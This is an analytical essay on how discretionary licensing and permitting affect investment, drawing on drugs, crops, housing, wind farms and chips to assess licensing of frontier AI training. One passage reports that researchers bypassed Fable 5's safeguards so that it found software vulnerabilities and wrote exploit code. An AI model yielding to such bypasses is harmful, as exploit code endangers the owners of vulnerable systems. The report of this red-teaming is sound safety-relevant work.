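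Small companies were less likely to be the first to market a new type of medical device. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among first entrants than among followers, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Small companies may have been avoiding a long and uncertain review, but they may also have lacked the money to develop a new type of device. Because the sample contains only devices that the FDA eventually approved, it can't show how many companies gave up.

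Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, gets closer to counting the missing projects by looking at what companies did when the FDA relaxed its rules. The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device to a less strictly regulated class, and Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that it didn't move. When devices moved from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent, and the number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600 percent. Innovation increased most among small, inexperienced firms. Serious injuries and malfunctions didn't rise by a statistically significant amount.

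Devices in the middle class usually still need FDA clearance, so these companies were responding to a cheaper and quicker review, not to the end of licensing. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms in which the strictest process cost $75 million on average and the middle one $24 million. Saving $51 million could determine whether a small device company goes ahead, but it is about 5 percent of a $1 billion AI project. The study also covers only established types of device, whose risks the FDA already understood. The largest AI models are at an earlier stage, when engineers are still discovering how a product can fail, and Rogers warns that relaxing the rules at that stage may encourage innovation but also raise risk.

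### Projects dropped after another company's bad news

When a company drops a project after a regulator's decision, it is hard to know whether the decision was the reason, because the company may have known for months that the product was failing. Carpenter, in *Reputation and Firm Project Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium*, avoids this problem by studying other companies, which could hardly have predicted bad FDA news about someone else's drug. Using more than 15,000 drug projects from 1989 to 2003, he measured how far a company's share price fell when such news about its drug arrived, then counted how many projects other companies dropped in that month and the next.

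A 10 percent fall in the first company's share price raised the rate at which the others dropped projects by 3 to 4 percent. The effect on any single project is small. If companies would normally drop 100 of 5,000 projects in a month, they would drop 103 or 104 instead. The effect was larger after negative decisions by the FDA's advisory committees and after requests for more data.

Part of the effect might come through financial markets. Bad FDA news about one company can lower the share prices of similar companies and make it harder for them to raise money. According to *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation*, public companies may suspend drug projects in a falling market even when the drugs are no worse than those they keep developing. Carpenter does not conclude whether dropping the projects helped or harmed patients, because that depends on what the drugs would have done.

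His result suggests that a refusal also affects other applicants. If officials refused one AI developer's training run, other developers would probably lower their estimates of their own chances of approval. They might lower them a lot, because only a few companies train the largest models, so each decision would be a large part of the available evidence.

### Why BASF and Monsanto withdrew from Europe

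The European Union's system for approving genetically modified crops let politicians block a crop after scientists had accepted it. The European Food Safety Authority first reviewed the crop's safety. If its opinion was favourable, the European Commission usually proposed approval and the member states voted. They often failed to reach the large majority needed to approve or reject the crop. The decision then fell to the Commission, which could take years to act.

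BASF, a German chemical company, first applied in 1996 to grow Amflora, a potato modified to produce starch for industry. The food safety authority gave a favourable opinion in 2005, but the Commission approved the potato only in March 2010, after BASF had sued it for failing to decide. In January 2012 BASF stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers and announced that it would move its plant science headquarters to North Carolina. It said that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology.

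At first BASF continued its existing applications, as one would expect of a company that had already paid most of the cost. A year later it dropped its applications for three more potatoes, citing regulatory uncertainty and the threat of vandals destroying its fields. In July 2013 Monsanto, the American seed company, said it would withdraw its pending requests to grow new modified maize, soybeans and sugar beet in the EU. It kept seeking permission to import modified crops grown elsewhere.

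These withdrawals are among the clearest cases of companies giving up under a discretionary system, but weak demand could plausibly explain them instead. Monsanto cited poor commercial prospects. Starch producers could already get conventionally bred potatoes that did much the same job as Amflora. Monsanto's MON 810 maize had been legal to grow since 1998, yet in 2012 European farmers planted it on only about 129,000 hectares, or around 1 percent of the EU's maize area.

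That figure partly reflects regulation too, since several countries had banned MON 810 despite the EU's approval. In Spain, which allowed it and had a serious problem with the pest it resists, farmers planted it on roughly 30 percent of their maize land. Public opposition led politicians to vote against the crops and made farmers and food companies wary of them, so it isn't possible to say how much regulation and weak demand each contributed to the withdrawals. Demand seems to have mattered a lot, though. The import applications also went through scientific review and divided votes, but Monsanto thought them worth pursuing because European farmers wanted imported animal feed.

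Some applicants kept their applications open despite long delays. The American company Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow a modified maize and was still waiting in February 2014, when 19 of the 28 EU member states opposed the crop but fell short of the majority needed to reject it. Keeping an application open can cost little once a company has submitted its evidence.

Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity suggests that AI developers have stronger demand than BASF or Monsanto had, so a developer that expected a long political fight over a training licence would have more reason to persist. But the dispute over crops shows that meeting the scientific requirements doesn't protect an applicant if the final decision is political.

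### Carpenter's assessment of approval for frontier AI

Carpenter has also considered whether the FDA's approach would suit the most advanced AI models, in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and, with Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). He and Ezell define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum amount of experimentation and bases licensing decisions at least partly on the results. They think a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the possible harms, the harms may spread from one system or user to others, and many parties help to build and use a model.

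The first of these problems would make a developer's investment harder to plan. A drug company applies to sell a particular substance for a particular disease. But an AI developer can retrain a model after release, connect it to new software or let customers adapt it, and might not know which of these changes needs another licence. Makers of medical devices face a similar problem, and since 2022 American law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes to a device in advance, including software updates.

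The lack of reliable probabilities matters because a licensing system needs tests that distinguish safe products from unsafe ones. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm with a good product can improve its chances of approval by testing it. If AI safety tests revealed little, a developer couldn't improve its chances this way. Officials would have to rely on first impressions or the developer's reputation, and good and bad projects would have similar chances of approval.

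Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval regulation altogether. They expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules, and think better testing could overcome some of the problems. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, also expect AI regulation to become more precise over time. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision, partly because they assume developers of the largest models can handle regulatory uncertainty. The device studies give some reason to accept that assumption for a company as large as Google or OpenAI, but not for a small one trying to join them.

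### Delay, patents and permission to experiment

Drug companies can tolerate long reviews partly because patents keep competitors out once the drug is on sale. Review uses up part of the patent's life, but American law can restore up to five years. In the EU, device makers get no such extension, and *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports a model in which an extra three years of protection would increase development effort by about 13 percent. AI developers usually have no patent that could keep rivals from releasing a similar model, so extending patents would do little to compensate them for a slow licence.

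AI models also lose value faster than drugs and devices do. If a model's value fell by 25 percent a year, the extra 7.2-month delay that Stern found for new devices would reduce it by about 16 percent. If its value halved each year, the same delay would reduce it by about 34 percent. Estimates from drugs and devices may therefore understate how many AI projects a slow review would end.

Most of this evidence is about permission to sell, whereas a training licence controls whether a developer may run its main experiment. American drug law is more permissive at the corresponding stage. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must tell the FDA, but can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. If the FDA later refuses to approve the drug for sale, the company still has its trial results, and can add to them and apply again. If officials rejected an AI developer's training plan,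 the developer could answer their doubts only with evidence from smaller models, which might not behave like the large one it wanted to train.

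## What have discretionary permits done to building projects?

A building permit is closer to a training licence than a drug approval is, because the developer needs it before starting the main work. In Los Angeles, discretionary permits make housing projects slower and harder to schedule, and builders pay about 50 percent more for empty land that already has its permits. The number of projects that permits stop is less clear, because most records cover only projects that were approved. Offshore wind companies have continued half-built projects even after the government ordered them to stop, and data center developers that lose one site often look for another.

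### Two routes to a permit in Los Angeles

*How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) describes two reviews that a housing proposal in the City of Los Angeles can face. The first is discretionary. City planners judge whether the project suits its surroundings, and opponents can appeal the decision to a commission of political appointees, which holds public hearings. In the second, the building department checks the plans against technical rules and must issue a permit if they comply.

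Planning review applies to any project that has 50 or more homes or needs an exception to the zoning rules. The 50-home limit works much like a compute threshold, since a developer can try to avoid officials' judgement by building 49 homes. But roughly three-quarters of projects with 20 to 49 homes still go through planning review, because so many of their developers request zoning exceptions.

Developers therefore partly choose their route by choosing what to build. If ambitious or awkward projects mostly take the discretionary route, a simple comparison will overstate the delay caused by discretion, because it will include delays that those projects would have had anyway. This is the main problem with all the Los Angeles evidence.

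In *Does Discretion Delay Development?*, Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues (2023) reduced the problem by comparing about 350 projects in a programme for housing near public transport, where fairly similar projects could follow either route. After accounting for differences in the projects and their neighbourhoods, they found that by-right projects got their permits 28 percent faster and that their approval times varied less. They acknowledge that some selection bias remains.

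In *By Transit, By-Right*, a policy brief, Manville, Gray and colleagues give the median number of days to approval without those adjustments.

| | By right | Discretionary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the transit programme | 434 | 487 | 53 |
| Outside the transit programme | 492 | 731 | 239 |

The by-right route was 11 percent shorter inside the programme and 33 percent shorter outside it. The larger gap probably partly reflects differences in the kinds of project that took each route. Even the fastest group waited well over a year, so a by-right licence for AI training could still be slow if officials had a lot to check.

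### Approval time and the supply of homes

*Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply* (Gabriel and Kung, 2024) covers all 2,677 apartment projects, with 120,213 homes, that the city permitted between January 2010 and November 2022 and that were either finished or still active. Approval took 652 days on average, from the first application to the building permit. Projects that needed no planning approval got their permits 197 days sooner than similar projects that did need it. An environmental impact report added 504 days, but only 28 projects needed one.

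Approval times were also hard to predict. Gabriel and Kung's statistical model included each project's size, height, district and required approvals, but its estimates of approval time were still typically off by about a year (a standard deviation of 378 days). Project characteristics explained only about a quarter of the variation in the total time from first application to finished building.

Their theory of why this matters is simple. A developer pays ζ a year while a project is in progress and sells the building for *p* when it is finished, *x* years later. At a discount rate *r*, the project is worth

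−ζ/*r* + (*p* + ζ/*r*) × e^(−*rx*)

Suppose a building will sell for $10 million, each year of development costs $1 million and the discount rate is 10 percent. A project that takes four years is worth $3.4 million, and one that takes three is worth $4.8 million, about 40 percent more.

Uncertainty about the approval date doesn't lower the average value and can raise it slightly, as in Jeon's example earlier. Gabriel and Kung assume that developers dislike risk, which is the only reason developers in their model dislike uncertain approval times. The assumption is reasonable for a small builder with one site and a bank loan, but it fits a large AI company less well.

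Gabriel and Kung then estimated what would have happened if approval times had been shorter or more predictable.

| Change in approval times | Increase in homes completed by November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Average 25% shorter, same uncertainty | 10.3% |
| Same average, uncertainty 25% lower | 2.2% |
| Both | 11.9% |

These figures include only projects that had already started. With shorter approvals, another 8,478 of their homes would have been finished before the study period ended. Most of this gain comes from faster approvals. Making approval times more predictable helps less because it shortens some and lengthens others.

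To estimate how many extra projects developers would have started, Gabriel and Kung compared the city's 15 council districts over time. They concluded that slow or erratic approvals in a district discouraged developers from starting projects there soon afterward. With this effect included, the 25 percent improvement would have raised production by 33.0 percent.

That second estimate is much less secure than the first. In a newer version of the paper, summarised in California YIMBY's *So Many Forms, So Few Homes*, the effect on existing projects is 13.5 percent and the total is 24.6 percent, so the estimated part due to new projects fell from about 21 percentage points to 11. A district's politics or property market could also affect both its approval times and the number of projects, and a rush of applications could slow approvals. Gabriel and Kung excluded permits that had closed or expired,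 so their data can't show how many developers gave up after applying.

### The price of land with permits

Some landowners in Los Angeles County get every permit for a building and then sell the land with the permits attached. The buyer can start work at once, but only on the approved design. Soltas and Gruber used this market to estimate what developers would pay to skip the permitting process. They collected property listings from 1995 to 2024 for 95,724 plots that were empty or suitable for redevelopment. They used a language model to identify which plots had permits from the estate agents' descriptions, and human reviewers agreed with the model on 92 percent of the listings it classed as fully approved.

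About 5 percent of the plots appeared in the listings both with and without permits. Soltas and Gruber compared prices for the same plot at different times, which removed the effect of permanent features such as its size or view. Permits raised the price of vacant land by 50 percent, or about $48 per square foot, but raised the price of plots with existing buildings by only 10 percent, partly because buyers of those plots also pay for the building.

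The timing of the price rises counts against the explanation that owners sought permits just as their neighbourhoods became fashionable, when prices would have risen anyway. Prices showed no upward trend until about two years before the permits were complete, which is also when listings began to mention applications in progress. Extra controls for changes in the neighbourhood reduced the premium by only about 6 percentage points.

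The premium measures the cost of the whole permitting process, not just the cost of discretion. It covers technical checks as well as planning review, and includes part of the cost of drawing up the plans. Soltas and Gruber put architects', engineers' and similar costs at 12.6 percent of the value of unpermitted land, some of which a builder would have to pay under any system.

Waiting accounts for much of the rest. Owners who sold land with permits had typically taken three years to get them after buying the site. At a discount rate of 10 percent, an investor who buys land for $1 million and waits three years has to sell it for $1.33 million to break even. Soltas and Gruber, also using 10 percent, attribute between 27 and 45 points of the 50-point premium to delay and the risk of not finishing. They attribute the remainder to the effort of getting the permits, but can't rule out that waiting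 explains all of it.

Permitted plots were also more likely to have a finished building within four years of sale. The share was 8 to 12 percentage points higher than the roughly 35 percent expected without permits. Some difference remained after ten years, which suggests that permitting stops some projects as well as delaying others. But this comparison is between different plots, and builders who work quickly may be the ones who pay most for permitted land. The ten-year result is also sensitive to what Soltas and Gruber control for. They cite surveys of Californian planners, which suggest that developers often abandon proposals during review.

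The housing industry has found ways to shield builders from the risk of refusal. Soltas and Gruber estimate that specialists who buy land, get permits, and resell it account for 70 to 80 percent of permitted plots. The two largest American homebuilders control about 80 percent of their land through options that they intend to exercise only after getting approval. An option costs much less than the land, so a builder loses little money if the permit is refused.

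AI developers would find this harder to copy. A training licence would probably belong to one company, as the charter in the Sanders–Casar bill would, so a specialist couldn't obtain one and sell it. Developers could buy options on computing capacity if suppliers offered them, but most of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay even if it doesn't use the chips.

### Norwegian dams and a promised subsidy

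The Los Angeles studies can't separate the risk that officials will refuse an application from doubt about future rules. Evidence from small hydropower plants in Norway comes closer to isolating doubt about future rules, because the plants' owners already had licences but didn't know whether the government would introduce a subsidy.

A licence gave its owner five years to start building, and the owner could normally get another five. From 2001 the government discussed green certificates, which would pay renewable electricity producers extra for each unit. Talks with Sweden about a joint market failed in February 2006. The government then proposed a smaller subsidy, dropped it and returned to the talks in December 2007. One investor said in 2009 that his plant might already be profitable, but "we're waiting to see what the government has up its sleeve".

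An owner had good reason to wait, because building too early might mean missing a large subsidy. On the figures in Fleten, Heggedal and Linnerud's *Climate policy uncertainty and investment behavior*, the subsidy certificates would have added about two-thirds to the price of electricity in 2009. The paper estimates a chance of about 38 percent that the scheme would go ahead and include a plant of between 1 and 10 megawatts.

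Fleten and colleagues studied 214 licences granted between 2001 and 2008, and interviewed the owners of 185 of them. For each licence and year, they calculated whether the plant would make a profit if built at once, and whether building at once was worth more than waiting. Then they tested which calculation better predicted when owners invested.

The waiting calculation predicted investment only slightly better than simple profitability did. Its effect was statistically significant in one of six versions of the test, which assumed that owners worried about both electricity prices and the subsidy. In that version, the odds that an owner would invest were about 2.2 times as high when the calculation favoured investing. Simple profitability didn't significantly predict investment in any version. The researchers also judged the chances of a subsidy themselves, in steps of 25 percentage points,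 based on what politicians had said.

The version that worked best also assumed that owners didn't believe the energy minister's 2003 promise that plants whose construction started after 1 January 2004 could join any later scheme. If owners had believed it, they would have had much less reason to wait. Their scepticism was partly justified, since a draft law of December 2010 applied the promise only to plants smaller than 1 megawatt. A promise to exempt existing AI training runs from a future licence might reassure developers just as little, unless it was already law.

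*Investment timing under uncertain renewable energy policy* (Linnerud, Andersson and Fleten, 2014) found that utilities and other professional investors delayed investing because of a possible subsidy. Farmers and other amateurs didn't seem to delay, and built if a plant looked profitable. An earlier version, *Uncertain Climate Policy Decisions and Investment Timing* (2011), reported the same difference between investors with several licences and those with one.

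This may not be entirely because professionals understood the value of waiting. *Green electricity investment timing in practice* (2016) reports that the investors interviewed didn't use formal models of that value. One professional company told Fleten and colleagues that it built one plant at a time, even when several were profitable, to keep control of the work. In the data, this delay would look much like waiting for a subsidy.

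AI developers are professional investors, so they would probably respond to policy uncertainty more like the Norwegian utilities than the farmers. But the subsidy rewarded owners for building late, whereas a licensing law that exempted existing runs would reward developers for starting early.

### Stop-work orders on offshore wind farms

The government can halt a project it has approved, even after construction has begun. On 16 April 2025 the US Interior Department ordered the Norwegian company Equinor to stop building Empire Wind 1, a wind farm off New York, saying that the Biden administration had rushed the approval. Equinor valued the project and its port terminal at about $2.5 billion and said the stoppage was costing up to $50 million a week. The department let work resume on 19 May, after talks with New York's governor.

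On 22 August 2025 the US government stopped work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete, with 45 of its 65 turbines in place. The Danish company Ørsted and its partner had spent or committed about $5 billion. They told a federal court that the delay was costing more than $2 million a day and that cancellation would cost over $1 billion more. The judge let them resume work on 22 September.

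At those rates, the stoppages cost Equinor up to about $240 million and Revolution Wind's owners at least $60 million, or roughly 9 percent and 1 percent of what had been spent on each project. Investors feared larger losses, and Ørsted's shares fell about 16 percent on the first trading day after the Revolution Wind order, though the company was already in difficulty and had announced two weeks earlier that it needed to raise 60 billion Danish kroner. In July Equinor also cut the value of its American offshore wind assets by $955 million, which it attributed to tariffs and to regulatory changes that had hurt its prospects for future projects.

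The department tried again on 22 December, when it cited national security grounds to suspend five wind farms under construction, including Empire Wind 1 and Revolution Wind. By early February 2026 federal judges had allowed work to resume on all five.

None of the companies gave up a project it was already building, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a wind farm costs $5 billion, will be worth $6 billion when finished, and is 80 percent complete when the government stops it. The owner needs to spend only $1 billion more to finish it. If waiting costs $2 million a day, the owner should be willing to wait a year if the chance that work can resume is at least 15 percent.

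On the same numbers, the case for building is much weaker before construction starts. The expected profit is $1 billion, and a permanent stop at the 80 percent stage would waste $4 billion, so a 20 percent chance of such a stop would wipe out the expected profit. The threat of revocation can therefore deter new projects even if no company ever abandons an existing one.

Atlantic Shores, a joint venture between Shell and the French utility EDF to build a wind farm off New Jersey, had its main federal approval but hadn't begun building at sea. Shell wrote off nearly $1 billion in January 2025, shortly after Trump froze new approvals for offshore wind. In June the venture asked New Jersey to cancel its contract to sell the power. Costs had also been rising for years, so the change in federal policy wasn't its only problem.

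A developer that lost its licence during a training run would be in a position somewhat like Ørsted's, with most of the money spent and a strong reason to go to court. But even a one-month delay like Revolution Wind's would matter more to the developer, because rivals could release a similar model in the meantime, whereas the wind farm had no competitor for its site.

### Counting blocked data centers

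Data centers are the building projects most closely tied to AI training, and American developers usually need permission from a city or county to build them. If the site isn't zoned for a data center, elected officials can generally refuse after a public hearing. Opposition has grown quickly, mostly over electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, reported that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the following three months. Of the $64 billion, $18 billion was for blocked projects and $46 billion was for delayed ones that might still go ahead. Both totals count what developers said they would spend over many years, so they are far larger than the money anyone lost.

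Heatmap Pro, which sells developers information about local opposition, counted at least 25 projects cancelled after such opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power in total. Heatmap Pro also found that developers eventually cancelled about 40 percent of the projects that met sustained opposition.

This is a more useful measure, but local opposition doesn't always cause the cancellations that follow it. The developer may have failed to find a customer or a power supply. Developers also often pursue several sites for one data center and expect to drop most of them. The count could also be too low, because a company that expects a hostile hearing may never announce its plan.

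Some of the best-known refusals moved a project or changed its design. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data center called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that used much less water. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. Three months later the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved a large expansion of Microsoft's data centers there. A count of cancelled projects would include Caledonia, even though Microsoft was still building nearby.

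A statewide rule leaves developers fewer places to go, but an exemption can let them avoid it, much as moving to a neighbouring village lets them avoid a local rule. The Texas pause of August 2026 exempted data centers that supply their own power. A developer that could get gas turbines would have reason to redesign its project around them, which might cost more but would be better than waiting for the pause to end. Smaller companies would find this harder, because turbine makers have long waiting lists and favour large orders.

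Limits on data centers and limits on training also have opposite effects on the price of computing capacity. If local governments block enough data centers, chips that already have power become scarcer and more valuable. A developer with such chips would then lose less if officials refused its training run, because other users would pay more for them. Stopping every large run, as described earlier, would lower the price of renting chips.

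### Fixed sites and movable computing

Estimates from building projects probably overstate what an AI developer would waste if officials refused a licence. The developer could usually use its chips for other work, while a half-built apartment block or wind farm is worth little for any other purpose. The estimates also come mostly from local or regional permits, which leave a company free to build elsewhere in the same country, but a developer that wanted to avoid a federal training licence would have to consider moving the run abroad.

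The evidence on slow decisions applies more directly, and probably understates the cost to AI developers. Land in Los Angeles keeps most of its value while its owner waits for a permit, and the finished homes will be worth about as much two years later. If an AI model lost 25 percent of its value each year, a 652-day wait for approval, the Los Angeles average, would remove about 40 percent of it.

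Unpredictable approval dates would also make it harder for AI developers to plan their chip supply. A landowner can wait for the permit before hiring builders, but an AI developer has to book its chips long before its licence arrives. If approval came a year later than expected, the developer could be paying for chips that it can't yet use for training, and if it came a year earlier, the developer could have too few chips.

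Los Angeles officials approved about 200 apartment projects a year in Gabriel and Kung's data. Developers could learn from many recent decisions but still couldn't predict approval times well. A federal AI regulator might decide only a few applications a year, and its first applicants would have almost no past decisions to learn from.

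## What happened when governments controlled AI models and chips case by case?

Governments have already used discretionary powers over individual AI models and chips. In June 2026 the United States took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days. It has also set up a voluntary review of new models and required Nvidia to get licences for chips it sells to China. China reviews AI services before the public can use them. Most of the companies affected kept spending heavily afterwards. But these powers cover the release or sale of existing products, so we can't tell from them how a developer would respond if officials could refuse it permission to train. AI spending was also rising so fast that a company could invest less than it had wanted to and still report an increase.

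### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department restricted both under its power to control exports for national security, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Because American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, the order covered foreigners living in the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

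The US government's directive gave Anthropic no time to prepare. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no specific details of the government's concern. The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With a few weeks' notice, it might have been able to add identity checks and keep serving Americans.

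The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the argument, replied that much weaker models could do the same, and that recalling every model with such a narrow flaw would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test the safeguards in the weeks before launch, but that cooperation didn't protect it.

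Anthropic publicly disputed the evidence while negotiating in private. It sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, according to Fortune (2026). It also trained a new automated filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

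The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to help test them, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Because these commitments cover future models, they could make later releases slower and more expensive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). A developer planning its next model would struggle to tell how to meet that standard.

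Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what the shutdown cost. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day, so all of its products together would have earned about $2.3 billion in 18 days. Only part of this was at risk, because its other models stayed available. If the two new models would have brought in a quarter of revenue, and customers moved half of that spending to older Claude models, Anthropic would have lost about $290 million. (Both shares are invented.)

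The delay itself probably reduced the models' value only slightly. If a model loses 25 percent of its value each year, it loses about 1.4 percent in 18 days. But on 12 June, nobody outside the government knew how long the order would last. A 10 percent chance that it was permanent would have reduced the models' expected value by 10 percent, about seven times the loss from the actual delay.

### Anthropic's spending and fundraising afterwards

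Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the order came. It had filed draft paperwork on 1 June, just after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* noted that the planned sale added to the pressure on Anthropic while one of its key products was off the market. That pressure may have strengthened the government's bargaining position.

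The sale went ahead anyway. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, reports that by September, when AI safety had become a much bigger public issue, several sources still expected it in 2026. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column hostile to the company, gives a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion at the sale. That is about 55 percent above the May figure, though any new money from investors would account for part of the rise.

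The company also kept increasing its spending on computing capacity. It made expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter and signed more long-term contracts in the autumn. Its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, but thezvi attributes this to disappointing Claude models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, customers' dislike of Fable's data-retention rules and perhaps the season. The shutdown was probably not the main cause, because it had ended by the time the quarter began.

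There is no visible sign that the order reduced Anthropic's investment, but this is weak evidence that it had no effect. Anthropic had already paid to train the models, so it had a strong reason to win back the right to sell them, as the offshore wind companies did. It might also have committed to even more capacity without the order. Other developers are a poor comparison because they could expect the same treatment and may have changed their own plans.

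### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the restriction, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models described earlier. He had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he postponed the signing because he disliked parts of the order, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Developers had less than two weeks between the abandoned version and the final one.

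The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design the details. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, but can't look up the threshold when planning a training run. The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, so the public might have to wait more than 30 days.

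The order makes none of this compulsory and disclaims any mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless describes it as voluntary "in form", because it also creates classified benchmarks and a review period that the government manages. The disclaimer also doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic within days. A developer that turned down the voluntary review might reasonably fear the same treatment.

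The government reportedly sought limits on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Under the order, officials could ask OpenAI to hold the model back or give it to selected partners first, but OpenAI could refuse. A compulsory limit would have needed a separate legal power, such as export controls. Unless officials used one, OpenAI accepted any limits voluntarily, though perhaps with Anthropic's experience in mind.

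A 30-day review should have little effect on investment if it always ends on time. During the review, a model would lose about 2.3 percent of its value if that value falls by 25 percent a year, or 5.5 percent if it halves each year, though the developer could still use the model internally. In the one-application model, a project that costs $1 billion and is worth $2 billion would still be well worth funding after either loss, but one worth $1.02 billion would not be worth funding after even the smaller loss.

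### Export licences for Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's case is the longest of these and the best documented financially. The United States first restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China in 2022, then tightened the published limits in October 2023. Nvidia designed a less powerful chip for Chinese customers, the H20, to stay within the new limits, and could sell it without a licence for more than a year.

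On 9 April 2025, US officials told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Five days later, they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had built the H20 to comply with the old rule, and by then it had large stocks of finished chips and parts.

| Period | Change in terms | Effect that Nvidia reported |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20 | $4.5 billion write-down; another $2.5 billion of chips it couldn't ship that quarter |
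| July and August 2025 | The US promises licences, then grants some and expects at least 15 percent of revenue | No H20 sales to China in the quarter to July; about $650 million to a customer elsewhere |
| Autumn 2025 | Chinese officials discourage purchases | H20 sales of about $50 million in the quarter to October |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | The US allows the more powerful H200 case by case, for 25 percent of revenue | No revenue from H200 sales to China by late February 2026 |

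Nvidia's H20 write-down gives a rough measure of how much of the spending on a specialised product is sunk. Nvidia first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 stock and orders to suppliers. It reduced the loss to $4.5 billion by reusing some materials, and reversed another $180 million when it sold chips outside China. It therefore recovered about a fifth of the original estimate, which puts the sunk share near 80 percent. In contrast, very little of Anthropic's spending on computing capacity would have been sunk in 2026, because it could have moved that capacity to waiting customers.

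With so much at risk, Nvidia had good reason to wait for both a licence and firm orders before making more chips. Suppose a chip sells for twice what it costs to make and 80 percent of that cost is sunk. By the earlier formula, Nvidia should make chips before knowing whether it can sell them only if the chance of approval is above about 44 percent. If the government also takes 15 percent of the revenue, this threshold rises to about 53 percent.

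Nvidia's behaviour roughly fits this. In August 2025 it left H20 sales to China out of its revenue forecast, although it said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips that quarter if political problems eased. The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the H20. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had moved manufacturing capacity from H200 chips for China to its next generation of products. Later that month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Chinese orders had arrived and the company was restarting H200 production.

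An American licence didn't guarantee sales, because China could also refuse the chips. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20's security in July 2025 and discouraged companies from buying it. AMD, a smaller chipmaker that needed licences for a similar product, did better. It wrote off about $800 million in 2025, then reversed about $360 million of that in the fourth quarter, when its sales to China were $390 million.

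The restrictions didn't noticeably reduce Nvidia's investment in new products. It spent $4.0 billion on research and development in the quarter of the April restriction and $4.7 billion two quarters later. But demand outside China was so strong that Nvidia could sell nearly everything else it made, and it could spread the cost of designing chips over many other markets. A developer refused permission to train a model, by contrast, couldn't sell that model in any market.

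Tencent, one of China's largest developers of AI models, spent about 24 percent less on capital investment in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. It said its spending for the year would be lower than planned because of the supply of AI chips. This is direct evidence that export controls can reduce investment by AI developers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of discretion, because Tencent would also have lacked chips under a clear and permanent ban.

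### China's review of public AI services

China comes closest to requiring a licence for AI models, though only for services offered to the public. The government published draft rules in April 2023 and final ones in July, which took effect on 15 August. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. The rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model before applying.

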